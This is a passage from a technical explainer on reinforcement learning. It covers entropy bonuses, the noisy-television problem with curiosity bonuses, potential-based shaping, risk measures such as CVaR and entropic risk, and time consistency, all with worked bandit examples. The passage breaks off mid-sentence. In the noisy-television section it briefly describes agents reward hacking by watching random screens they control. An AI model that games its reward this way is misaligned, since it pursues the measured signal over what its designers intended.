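Eysenbach and Levine also cover changes in how the environment responds to actions, but with more conditions. To earn a given reward robustly, the agent must train on a more pessimistic reward, which combines the logarithm of the original with a term for the environment's randomness. That term is hard to calculate without a good model of the environment. The protection also requires a fairly large entropy coefficient.

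They trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal and then put an obstacle in the way. The agent trained without an entropy bonus almost always hit the obstacle because it had learned only one route. The agent trained with the bonus had learned many routes, and some of them still worked. In a peg-insertion task, both agents coped with small shifts of the hole, only the agent trained with the bonus coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither coped with larger ones.

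In a bandit, the designer can undo the loss after training by always taking the most probable arm, which is the risky one. This can fail when there is more than one step. Suppose the agent first chooses between two rooms. One has a single lever that gives a reward of 0.6, and the other has ten levers that each give 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the first room has a value of 0.6 and the second has a value of 0.5 + 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.73, because choosing among ten equal levers adds an entropy bonus. The agent enters the second room 79% of the time. If the designer makes it always take its most probable action, it enters the room with the lower reward every time.

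*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a similar trap with continuous actions. The agent first moves to a good state or a bad one, then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and anything else earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The entropy of a uniform choice over an interval is the logarithm of its width, so with an entropy coefficient of 1, the good state is worth about 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61 and the bad state is worth −1 + ln 2 = −0.31. The agent therefore prefers the bad state, because it can choose at random there without lowering its reward.

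They prove that such traps can be added to any problem with continuous actions. The added states leave the truly optimal policy unchanged, but they can make the entropy objective favour any policy, including the worst one. Longer training does not help, because the result concerns the policy the method converges to. A constructed trap doesn't show that ordinary tasks contain one, so they also compare two widely used algorithms on six control tasks. Soft actor-critic (SAC) represents methods with an entropy objective, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) represents methods without one.

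SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It learned well with a simplified model of the quadrotor, but with a realistic model it always failed, while PPO could succeed. To find out whether entropy was responsible, Zhang and colleagues used SAC's own data to train a second set of values without the entropy term. At the critical moments in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks, these plain values favored the right action, unlike SAC's. The agent performed better on both tasks when it could switch to the plain values wherever the two sets disagreed strongly, although Zhang and colleagues consider this method impractical for large problems.

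SAC did better on the other three tasks. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the entropy term led the agent to lean forward even though its current reward estimates favoured a more stable pose. Leaning was risky but made higher rewards possible later. Here, the same distortion that crashed the quadrotor helped the agent move away from a mediocre policy.

The two papers are compatible. Eysenbach and Levine test agents in environments that change after training, where it helps to have several ways to succeed. The tasks on which Zhang and colleagues found SAC failing leave very few good actions at critical moments. An entropy agent can still act precisely if mistakes lose enough reward compared with the entropy bonus. Eysenbach and Levine's agent did so in a navigation task, varying its route only after it had passed an area where it could lose reward. In the two-room example, multiplying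 all rewards by ten reduces visits to the worse room from 79% to about 0.05%. A designer should therefore compare the entropy coefficient with the reward lost in the states where a wrong action does the most damage.

### Novelty bonuses that never fade

A count bonus fades as the agent revisits a state, but a bonus for prediction error can last forever when outcomes are random, as they are on the risky arm. Suppose the two-armed bandit gains a third arm that gives no reward but shows a screen of ten pixels, each black or white at random. The best prediction for each pixel is one half, so the squared error is 0.25 per pixel, or 2.5 for the screen. If the agent adds its squared error to the reward, the screen scores 2.5, the risky arm 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84 and the safe arm 0.5. The agent therefore keeps choosing the screen even when it has nothing left to learn, and earns on average 0.6 less per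 round than it would on the risky arm.

Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*. The agent treats aleatoric uncertainty as if it were epistemic. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem appeared soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber's first work on curiosity in 1991. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that even an agent with a perfect model would seek out the most random transitions, and tests the problem by adding a television to a maze. A poor model or a partial view of the environment can cause the same problem without true randomness, because the agent's predictions never become accurate.

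One proposed solution is to ignore anything the agent can't influence. This works for a television that is always on, but it fails if the agent holds the remote control, because its own actions then produce the random pictures. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the resulting behaviour as reward hacking, since the agent maximises the reward it was given without doing what the designer wanted.

A more direct solution rewards the agent for *reducing* its prediction error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) both take this approach. *Curiosity-Critic* tests it on a 30 × 30 grid, half of which shows a new random pattern of 200 bits on every visit. The error there never falls below about 7.07 on average, so a bonus for raw error continues indefinitely, while a bonus for improvement falls to zero once the agent can't predict any better. In the three-armed example, a bonus for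 improvement would drop to zero on the screen, and the agent would go back to comparing 0.5 with 0.6. Improvement is hard to measure reliably, though, because a single error can be smaller than the last one by luck.

A bonus can distract an agent from its task even without a television. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested this on Atari video games. Earlier studies had used different agents and lengths of training, so it was unclear how much the bonuses contributed. Taïga and colleagues trained the same agent, Rainbow, with each of several bonuses for 200 million frames. They tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very sparse rewards.

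The bonuses did help on that game. Epsilon-greedy performed poorly, while the agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points and one based on pseudo-counts reached 5,000. But on most of the other games regarded as hard to explore, epsilon-greedy was about as good as the bonuses and sometimes better. The pseudo-count bonuses reduced scores on every easier game except *Seaquest*, while curiosity and random network distillation matched epsilon-greedy.

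This was a small selection of games, and the version of random network distillation left out other techniques that had contributed to its published results. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reported a more favourable result across 60 Atari games, where a count-based bonus gave better overall scores than no bonus after 200 million frames. That paper used a different learning algorithm, so the benefit of a bonus may depend on the agent.

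In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) later compared the same agent with and without a random network distillation bonus on 61 games. On average across games, the bonus was about as likely to lower the score as to raise it, with an estimated probability of 0.49 that the agent would score higher with the bonus (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). The bonus still helped greatly in a few games with sparse rewards, so avoiding bonuses altogether would also be a mistake.

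### Removing the bias

The simplest remedy is to reduce exploration over time. In the cliff-walking task, SARSA then learns the shortest route, provided the agent continues learning while ε falls. Lowering the temperature has the same effect on an entropy agent. Shrinking the coefficient on a prediction-error bonus eventually makes the agent leave the television, which happens below about 0.27 in the three-armed example.

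The schedule for an exploration bonus is hard to choose. Chen and colleagues found that a bonus that shrank at a fixed rate outperformed a constant one, but games differed in when exploration was useful. In *Carnival*, their adaptive method increased exploration towards the end of training, when a fixed schedule would have been reducing the bonus, and the score jumped.

*Potential-based shaping* avoids the bias without a schedule, but it restricts the form of the bonus. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent

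F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Over a run, the discounted payments are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

Every potential except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so these cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

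In the cliff-walking task, Φ could be minus the number of moves from a cell to the goal, ignoring the cliff. With γ = 1, a step towards the goal then adds 1 to the reward and a step away subtracts 1. If a designer rewarded steps towards the goal without penalising steps away, an agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by going back and forth. With a bonus of 3, it would gain 3 − 2 = 1 on every round trip and might never finish.

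The guarantee requires the potential to depend only on the state, and the shaping rewards to use the same discount factor γ as the task. If the run never ends, the potentials must also stay bounded and γ must be below 1. Shaping cannot replace exploration bonuses in general. For example, a bandit has only one state, so the shaping reward is the same for both arms and does nothing to make the greedy agent try the other arm. Shaping is useful when the designer already knows roughly which states are promising.

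Another option is to use one policy to explore and another to maximize the task reward, as Q-learning already does in a simple way. DeepMind's Never Give Up agent (2020) extends this idea to novelty bonuses. It trains one network to represent a family of policies that weight the bonus differently, including one that gives it no weight. That policy can learn from the others' experience while optimizing only for the task reward. Its successor, Agent57, uses separate networks to estimate the values of the task reward and the bonus, and a bandit algorithm to choose which policy to run next. It was the first agent to score above the standard human baseline on all 57 games of the usual Atari set.

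This approach depends on learning well from another policy's data. If the behaviour policy tosses a coin for each of 20 choices, as in the earlier example of sparse rewards, only about one run in a million matches a target policy that always chooses correctly. An unbiased estimate that weights whole runs must give that run a weight of about a million, which makes the estimate extremely noisy. Q-learning avoids such weights by updating one step at a time, but it still needs data on the relevant actions.

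Keeping two policies is not enough. Chen and colleagues tested a method that trained separate policies and kept them close together. On the games where the bonus was useful, the method's average PPO-normalised score was 1.5, compared with 385 for the ordinary bonus.

Their own method, *extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation* (EIPO), adds a constraint. The agent maximises task reward plus bonus, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. Nobody knows the best possible task reward in advance, so the program trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses that as the standard. The first policy maximises

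(1 + λ) × task reward + bonus,

and the program adjusts λ during training. If the first policy earns less task reward than the second, λ rises and the bonus matters less. If it earns more, λ falls and the agent explores more freely. In the three-armed example, λ would have to rise above 2.77 for the risky arm to score higher than the screen.

Across the 61 Atari games, EIPO had an estimated probability of 0.65 of outscoring the agent without a bonus and 0.59 of outscoring the agent with a shrinking bonus. On the games where a bonus helped, EIPO's average score was 436, compared with 385 for the ordinary bonus, but the confidence intervals were so wide that the difference may be due to chance. EIPO kept the benefit of a bonus on hard games while avoiding much of the harm on easy ones.

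In theory the constraint prevents the bonus from lowering the task reward, but this guarantee depends on how well the second policy performs. If that policy is stuck on the safe arm, the constraint requires only 0.5 a round. The program also estimates each policy's return from data collected by the other, which works only while the two policies are similar. With a different curiosity bonus and the same starting settings, the gains were less consistent, so EIPO may not entirely remove the need for tuning.

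### Testing with exploration on and off

A designer can look for this bias by freezing the agent after training and running it twice, once with its usual exploration and once always taking its preferred action. Both scores should include only task reward, not entropy or novelty bonuses. In the running example, an epsilon-greedy agent that has learned the correct averages scores 0.595 with exploration and 0.6 without it, and the difference comes entirely from its random pulls.

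If the score falls when exploration is off, the policy depends on its randomness. The two-room agent averages 0.521 with its usual randomness because it sometimes enters the better room. With exploration off, it always enters the worse room and earns 0.5. This suggests a problem in the objective, which selecting actions differently at the end will not fix.

A small gap between the two scores can be misleading, however. On the cliff, SARSA's top-row route scores about −22 with exploration on and −17 with it off, while Q-learning scores about −50 and −13. SARSA has the smaller gap but the worse final policy. The television watcher may show no gap, since it earns nothing either way. The designer therefore also needs to test an agent that continues training while exploration and bonuses gradually shrink. If its score with exploration off improves, say from −17 to −13, the original setting was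 limiting what it learned. If the agent might be stuck, it is also worth training another from scratch without the bonus.

These comparisons need enough data to distinguish a real difference from luck. For the entropy agent at a temperature of 0.1, the expected gap is 0.027 per pull, and each condition needs about 2,300 pulls for the gap to be twice its standard error. For epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, the gap is only 0.005, and each condition needs about 75,000 pulls. In larger problems, the designer should also repeat the whole training run with several random seeds, because two agents with identical settings can learn different policies.

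## Stating how much risk the agent may take

These tests compare average scores, but two policies with similar averages can differ greatly in their bad runs. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second policy averages 5.5, but a designer might still prefer the first. To make the agent choose it, the designer needs a *risk measure* and a setting for how cautious the agent should be. A risk measure is a formula that turns a distribution of returns into a single score.

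### Three measures and where they switch arms

*Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) scores an arm by its *mean-variance*,

variance − ρ × mean,

and the agent picks the arm with the lowest score. Here ρ is the risk tolerance, not the reference policy of the KL formula. The safe arm scores −0.5ρ and the risky arm 0.24 − 0.6ρ, so the risky arm wins when ρ exceeds 2.4. The earlier objective of mean minus half the variance corresponds to ρ = 2, which is why it favoured the safe arm. At ρ = 0 the agent minimises variance and ignores the mean, and as ρ grows it approaches outcome maximisation. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* (2016) interprets ρ as the exchange rate in a constrained problem, such as getting the lowest variance for a given mean.

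Unusually high rewards increase variance, just as unusually low ones do. Suppose a third arm gives a reward of 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 5.5 with probability 0.1. It never gives less than the safe arm and averages twice as much, but its variance is 2.25. With ρ = 3, it scores −0.75 and the safe arm scores −1.5, so the agent chooses the safe arm, which has the lower and therefore better score.

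*Entropic risk* avoids that mistake. Its formula is

(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)],

where a negative β makes the agent risk-averse and a positive β makes it risk-seeking. For β close to zero, as Granados and Pacheco (2026) note in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, the score is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. To find where the agent switches arms, set the risky arm's score equal to 0.5 and write y for exp(β/2). This gives y = 0.4 + 0.6y², the same equation that gave the greedy agent's probability of failure, with solutions 1 and 2/3. The solution y = 1 means β = 0, where the score is simply the mean and the arms do not tie. The other gives β = 2 ln(2/3) = −0.81, and the risky arm wins for any β above that.

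An agent that uses entropic risk treats a given bet the same way whether it has already earned a lot of reward or almost none, because adding 10 to every outcome simply raises the score by 10.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In a single round, the risky arm's worst 40% of outcomes are all losses, so its CVaR is 0 up to α = 0.4 and (α − 0.4)/α above that, passing 0.5 at α = 0.8. CVaR does not depend on outcomes outside the worst fraction, so at α = 0.4 the risky arm would still score 0 if a win paid 1,000. The related *value at risk* is the return at the edge of the worst fraction, so it does not depend on how much worse the other outcomes in that fraction are. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) adds that value at risk can fail to reward diversification.

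The table gives the setting above which each measure favours the gamble, for the running example and for Skalse and Abate's.

| Choice | ρ | β | CVaR level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain, or 1 with probability 0.6 | 2.4 | −0.81 | 0.80 |
| 5 for certain, or 11 with probability 0.5 | 60.5 | −0.033 | 0.92 |

Much of the difference in ρ and β comes from the scale of the rewards. Multiplying the rewards in the running example by ten would raise the threshold for ρ to 24 and move the threshold for β to −0.081, but the CVaR threshold would stay at 0.8.

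### Over what period?

A CVaR level has no clear meaning until the designer says which return it applies to. Over n pulls, the risky arm's total has a mean of 0.6n and a standard deviation of √(0.24n). If the total is roughly normal, its worst 5% averages 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, or

0.6n − 1.01√n,

compared with 0.5n for the safe arm. The two are equal at about 102 pulls. The table uses exact probabilities for 1 and 10 rounds and the normal approximation for the rest.

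| Rounds | Safe total | Risky total, average | Risky total, average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 49.9 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 600 | 568 |

At the same 5% level, the safe arm therefore scores better over one round, the arms are about equal over 100, and the risky arm scores better over 1,000. By contrast, if the designer applies mean-variance or entropic risk to the total, the thresholds stay at 2.4 and −0.81 respectively for any number of rounds, because the pulls are independent and their means, variances and entropic scores add up.

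Under CVaR, taking some risky pulls can be worse than taking none or taking only risky ones. If a designer allows the risky arm on only 20 of 100 pulls, the average total is 52, but the worst 5% of totals average about 47, which is lower than with no risky pulls or with 100. Twenty risky pulls are too few for wins and losses to cancel out much, and they add little to the average.

The right period for measuring risk depends on who bears the losses. An investor who makes 1,000 small bets cares about the total. In the clinic, each reward belongs to a different patient, and a cure for one doesn't compensate another whose treatment failed. If the clinic applied CVaR to its yearly total, it could choose the risky drug and report very little risk, even though 40% of its patients got no benefit.

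### Whole-return and recursive risk

When a run has several steps, the designer can apply the risk measure once to the whole return or again at every step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) calls these static and dynamic risk. Static risk is easier to interpret, since CVaR at 5% is the average return over the worst 5% of runs. But optimizing static risk can lead the agent to abandon its own plan partway through a run.

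Gagne and Dayan illustrate this with CVaR at 10%. The agent makes a move that earns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to an unlucky state. There it can take 0 for certain, or gamble for 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, the unlucky state makes up the worst tenth of outcomes, so the agent plans to gamble there, which scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, compared with 0 for the certain option. But if it reaches the unlucky state and applies the same 10% level again, the gamble scores −2, so it takes the 0.

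This is *time inconsistency*. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes the general form, in which a decision maker judges Y riskier than Z in every state it might be in tomorrow, yet judges Z riskier than Y today.

One solution is for the agent to commit to its original assessment by changing the level as it goes. In the example, the level rises from 10% to 100% in the unlucky state, so the agent compares averages there and gambles as planned. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) explains that the adjusted level depends on the states and outcomes so far, so the agent must track the level.

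The other solution is to apply the measure recursively. The agent scores the last step, uses that score as the value of arriving there, scores the step before, and so on:

CVaR[r₀ + γ CVaR[r₁ + γ CVaR[r₂ + …]]].

*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that such nested measures are time-consistent and let the agent compute a state's value from the next state's, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but are hard to interpret.

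They can also be extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that three more unlucky steps, each with probability 0.1, can lead to a loss of 5. At the start, the probability of that loss is one in 10,000. Recursive CVaR at 10% carries the −5 back unchanged through every step, so the agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid it. In the running example, recursive CVaR at 5% scores each risky pull at 0 however many rounds there are, so the agent chooses the safe arm for all 1,000 rounds, although the worst 5% of risky runs average 68 more than the safe arm.

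Entropic risk avoids this conflict when rewards are undiscounted. Granados and Pacheco give the recursion

Q(s, a) = r + (1/β) log E[exp(β Q(s′, a′))],

which produces the same score as applying the formula once to the whole return. This works because entropic risk ignores past earnings, so the agent has no reason to change its mind after a good or bad start.

Gagne and Dayan also compared the CVaR methods on a grid where the agent earns 3 for leaving on the right, loses 2 for leaving on the left and loses 15 for slipping off the bottom. Moves to the right slip twice as often. At a CVaR level of 18%, the agent that commits to its first assessment heads right from every square. The agent that reapplies the same level to the remaining return sets off to the right but turns back after a slip. The recursive agent leaves on the left immediately. At much lower or higher levels, the three behave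 more alike.

Time consistency does not determine how cautious an agent should be. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) takes a given policy that no other policy uniformly beats and, under certain assumptions, constructs recursive risk measures that make that policy time-consistent.

### Learning the spread of returns

Ordinary Q-learning stores one average per action, which is not enough to calculate CVaR. *Distributional* reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution. A program might store 200 evenly spaced quantiles of the return for each action. After each move, it adds the reward to the discounted quantiles of the next state and uses the results as targets. It raises its estimate of the 5% quantile by 0.05 of a step when a target is above the estimate and lowers it by 0.95 of a step when a target is below, so the movements balance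 when 5% of targets are below the estimate. The average of the lowest ten quantiles estimates the CVaR at 5%.

Having the distribution of returns does not remove the inconsistency. If the program picks the action with the highest CVaR at the same level in every state, it behaves like the agent that abandons its plan. The distribution also describes only the randomness of returns. It leaves out the agent's uncertainty about them, which affects how the agent explores.

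A simpler method builds recursive risk into the learning rule. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply a utility function to the difference between the target and the current estimate, and prove that a version of Q-learning with this change converges. In one special case, the program multiplies positive differences by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, so disappointments count for more when κ is positive. For a single pull of the risky arm, the estimate m settles where

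0.6(1 − κ)(1 − m) = 0.4(1 + κ)m.

At κ = 0.2 this gives m = 0.5, so the agent prefers the safe arm when κ is higher than that.

### What an ordinary reward cannot express

Changing the reward would be simpler than changing the algorithm. Economists often model risk aversion with a concave utility function, under which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A designer might hope to find a new reward function whose return equals a concave utility of the original return.

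Skalse and Abate prove that this is generally impossible if the reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose two reward functions rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order by discounted return, with a discount factor of at least 0.5. Then their returns must satisfy

G₁ = b G₂ + a, with b > 0.

Rescaling returns and adding a constant does not change preferences based on expected return, so the second reward function adds no risk aversion. Therefore, no such reward can reproduce the standard exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utilities of a non-trivial return.

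Suppose the running example lasts two rounds, without discounting, and the designer values a total by its square root. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 are then worth 0, 1 and 1.41, so the first win must add 1 and the second only 0.41. But a bandit has a single state, so a reward that depends only on the state and the outcome of the pull is the same for both wins.

The result is limited because it compares all conceivable sequences, including those that can't occur in a particular environment. If the environment is a tree, in which the agent never returns to an earlier state, a reward can reproduce any transformation of the return. Skalse and Abate reply that building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would not produce the same behaviour in a different one. They also say it is unclear whether the condition on the discount factor is necessary, but most applications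 meet it.

Skalse and Abate also require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to make the right one optimal. A reward of 0 for a deterministic policy's actions and −1 for all others is enough to make that policy optimal. They choose the stronger requirement because algorithms rarely find the optimal policy in complex environments, so the ranking of the others matters. Also, a designer who could write down the desired policy would hardly need the agent to learn it.

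Agents can learn to avoid risk with algorithms designed for it, as the entropic recursion shows. This is consistent with the theorem because those algorithms change more than the reward.

### Adding the reward so far to the state

If the state includes the total reward so far, the designer can set each step's new reward to the change in the utility of that total. In the square-root example, this is 1 for the first win and 0.41 for the second. These new rewards add up to the utility of the final total, and ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise their expected sum.

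The extra information can also improve the policy. Suppose the agent has three pulls and wants to maximize the probability that its total is at least 2. If it can't see its total, its best policy is to pull the risky arm three times, which succeeds with probability 0.648. If it can see its total, it should pull the risky arm first. After a win, it should switch to the safe arm, since two safe pulls bring the total to exactly 2. After a loss, it should keep pulling the risky arm, since it needs two wins. This policy succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.744.

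Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, work out how far this approach extends. They call the running total of rewards, adjusted for discounting, the agent's *stock*. Without the stock, they report, methods that plan one step at a time can optimise only linear and exponential utilities, even in undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps. Tracking the stock lets these methods optimise any expected utility in such problems. The researchers also trained a single agent to reach different target scores in the video game *Pong*, using the stock to set the target.

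CVaR requires one more step. It is equal to the largest value, over all targets ν, of

ν − E[max(ν − return, 0)]/α.

For a fixed target, the agent minimises its expected shortfall, and its stock records how far it still is from the target. The program repeats this for a grid of targets and keeps the best one. For one pull of the risky arm at a level of 0.8, the best target is 1 and the expected shortfall is 0.4, so the CVaR is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, as before. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the error can be made as small as desired, but the designer still has to choose a wide enough range of targets.

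Planning one step at a time needs further conditions to work when discounted runs can go on forever. Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 1 and stop or wait another round, and it wants the highest probability of a positive discounted return. Waiting once doesn't lower that probability if the agent stops later, so planning one step at a time can lead it to wait forever. Ávila Pires and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by requiring, among other conditions, that a small change in returns can't cause a sudden jump in the score the agent maximizes.

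Mean-variance remains a problem even with the stock. If a sure return rises from 0 to 10 in half of the starting states, the score improves in each of those states. But at ρ = 2 the overall score gets worse, because the return now has a variance of 25 across starting states. An agent that makes the best choice in each state can therefore end up with a bad policy overall.

Adding the total reward so far to the state partly addresses Skalse and Abate's objection, since the designer needs only the reward history, not a detailed model of the environment. But the agent has to learn what to do for each combination of original state and reward total, which takes more data.

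### Choosing and recording a level

CVaR is usually the easiest risk measure to set because its level is a share of runs. The designer can first decide over what period gains can make up for losses, and then what share of runs, starting from the worst, to guard against. If the algorithm uses β or κ instead, the designer can try several values and choose the one that produces the desired lower tail of returns.

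In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Risk-Sensitivity*, Noorani (2023) ran such a test on the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. He varied β from −0.01 to 0.01 and reported the average reward and the CVaR at two levels for three pole lengths. Elsewhere, on the same task, he used β = ±0.1 with one algorithm and −0.001 and 0.005 with another. A value of β that suits one algorithm may therefore not suit another, even on the same task.

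Guarding only against the worst case is rarely sensible. Noorani notes that people accept a small daily chance of dying in a car crash, and that worst-case policies may be too conservative to use. In the running example, an agent that considers only the worst case would refuse the risky arm even if that arm won 99% of the time.

A useful record would be "CVaR at 5% of the total undiscounted reward over 100 rounds, applied to the whole return". For ρ or β, it should also include the algorithm and the scale of the rewards. The designer should also record how much average return the agent gives up by being cautious, compared with a risk-neutral policy. An agent that always takes the safe arm gives up 0.1 per round.

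To check the risk setting, the designer can plot the returns of the finished agent next to those of a risk-neutral one. If the setting is too cautious, the average falls but the lower tail barely improves, or gets worse. Over 1,000 rounds, the safe arm always earns 500, and the risky arm has less than one chance in a billion of earning less. An agent that picks the safe arm here probably has a risk level meant for single rounds. If the setting is too tolerant, the average is high but too many runs fall below what the designer can accept. Over ten rounds, the risky arm averages 6 against the safe arm's 5, but one run in six earns less than 5.

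Measuring the tail takes many test runs, since a CVaR at 5% calculated from 100 runs depends on only five of them. Poor returns across the whole distribution may also result from a numerical failure. With β = −1, a return of 200 enters the entropic formula as exp(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷, which leaves the program almost nothing to learn from. On the pole-balancing task, Granados and Pacheco found that learning these exponentials directly produced an optimal policy for only one of four values of β. When they used logarithms and limited the size of the updates, the agent learned an optimal policy for each of the four values.

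## Predicting how risk tolerance changes exploration

A risk setting that suits an agent that has finished learning can stop one that is still learning from finding out which arm is better. The earlier two-round problem, with a safe arm that gives 0.5 and a risky arm the agent knows nothing about, is an example. A risk-neutral agent tries the risky arm first and pulls it again only after a win. This plan gives an average total reward of 1.083, compared with 1.0 for pulling the safe arm twice.

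Under the agent's beliefs, the plan has three possible totals. It wins twice with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, for a total of 2. It wins and then loses with probability 1/6, for a total of 1. It loses first with probability 1/2 and takes the safe arm, for a total of 0.5. An agent that uses entropic risk compares the average of exp(β × total). Write y for exp(β/2). The plan then ties with two safe pulls when

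y⁴/3 + y²/6 + y/2 = y².

Multiplying by 6 and dividing by y gives 2y³ − 5y + 3 = 0, which factorises as

(y − 1)(2y² + 2y − 3) = 0.

The positive solutions are y = 1, which again is not a real tie, and y = (√7 − 1)/2 = 0.823, which means β = −0.39. An agent with a lower β takes the safe arm in both rounds. Other plans, such as pulling the risky arm only in the second round, score below 1.0 for every negative β.

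If the agent knew that the risky arm wins 60% of the time, it would choose that arm at any β above −0.81. At β = −0.5, it would therefore choose the arm if it knew the win rate, but it won't try the arm to find out. It scores the known arm at 0.539 a pull, above 0.5 for the safe arm. When it doesn't know the win rate, it scores the plan of trying the risky arm at 0.978, below 1.0 for staying with the safe arm.

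The threshold depends on how many rounds are left. With one round, any negative β makes the agent avoid the unknown arm. With three rounds, the same method gives 3y³ + 3y² + 4y − 6 = 0 and a threshold of −0.57. The agent with β = −0.5 does try the arm in this case, because it has two more rounds in which to use a good result.

Longer runs can make the agent more willing to explore, but when β is −1.39 or lower, it never tries the arm, however many rounds remain. For these values of β, y is at most 1/2, so a loss makes exp(β × total) at least twice as large as a safe pull would. The first pull loses with probability 1/2, so the losing outcomes alone add at least as much to the expected value of exp(β × total) as the safe arm would. Nothing after a win can offset this, and continuing after a loss doesn't help because another loss is then more likely. Yet an agent with β = −1.5 would pull an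 arm every round if it knew that the arm won 90% of the time.

### Chance and ignorance

When the agent first pulls the risky arm, it faces two kinds of uncertainty. It does not know the arm's win rate, which may be low, and even a good arm may lose by chance. The entropic formula above penalises both. A designer can separate them by scoring the plan in two stages.

For each possible win probability p, the plan's average total is p² + p/2 + 1/2. Applying the entropic formula to the distribution of these averages penalises only ignorance. To penalise only chance, we apply the formula separately for each p and then take the ordinary average of the scores. The results below use β = −0.5.

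| What the agent dislikes | Score of trying the arm first | Score of two safe pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.083 | 1.0 |
| Ignorance only | 1.037 | 1.0 |
| Chance only | 1.021 | 1.0 |
| Both | 0.978 | 1.0 |

Either dislike alone would leave the agent willing to try the arm, but the two together stop it.

The two penalties behave differently as data comes in. Suppose the agent commits to 100 more risky pulls. The variance of their total is

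100 × E[p(1 − p)] + 100² × Var(p),

where the first term comes from chance and the second from ignorance. Before any data, the terms are 17 and 833. Ignorance dominates because a low win rate would affect all 100 pulls at once, while independent good and bad luck partly cancels out. After 60 wins in 100 earlier pulls, the terms are 24 and 23. After 6,000 wins in 10,000 pulls, they are 24 and 0.24. A penalty on ignorance must therefore fade as the agent gathers data, while a penalty on chance never does.

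An agent that avoids uncertain arms may never collect the data that would reduce its uncertainty. Suppose it scores each arm by its estimated mean minus one standard deviation of its belief about that mean. An untried arm scores 0.5 − 0.29 = 0.21, so the agent takes the safe arm, learns nothing about the untried one and keeps scoring it at 0.21. If the agent saw someone else win 60 times in 100 pulls of the untried arm, it would score that arm at 0.55 and choose it. Upper confidence bound rules add the uncertainty instead of subtracting it, which is why they explore. Subtracting it makes more sense when an agent learns from fixed records and cannot test anything, or when a single bad test could do lasting damage.

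In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) address this kind of problem with a Bayes-adaptive planner that maximises the CVaR of the total return instead of its average. They show that the resulting policy is averse to both randomness in the environment and uncertainty about how the environment works.

In the two-round problem, an agent with this objective tries the unknown arm only at CVaR levels above 0.917. If it knew that the arm won 60% of the time, it would pull that arm first at any level above 0.72. (Near 0.72, its best plan is to take the safe arm after a win and gamble again after a loss.) At a level of 0.8, it therefore tries the risky arm if it knows the odds but avoids it if it doesn't, as the entropic agent did at β = −0.5.

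CVaR can also be interpreted as a game against an imaginary opponent. At level α, the opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. At 0.917, the opponent can make the totals of 0.5 and 1 each about 9% more likely, which is just enough to lower the plan's average from 1.083 to 1.0. Rigter and colleagues turn the planning problem into such a two-player game and approximate its solution with tree search and Bayesian optimisation.

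### The variance added by switching

In *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, Sani, Lazaric and Munos use a mean-variance objective and define an agent's risk as the variance of the rewards it collects within a run. Trying different arms can then increase risk even if no single arm is risky, an effect they call *exploration risk*. For example, if one arm always gives a reward of 0 and another always gives 1, neither has any variance, but an agent that alternates between them receives rewards with a variance of 0.25.

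The running example shows where the extra variance comes from. Let the agent pull the risky arm in a share f of rounds. The average reward is then 0.5 + 0.1f. Safe pulls lie 0.1f below this average, and risky pulls lie 0.1(1 − f) above it on average. The variance between the arms is therefore

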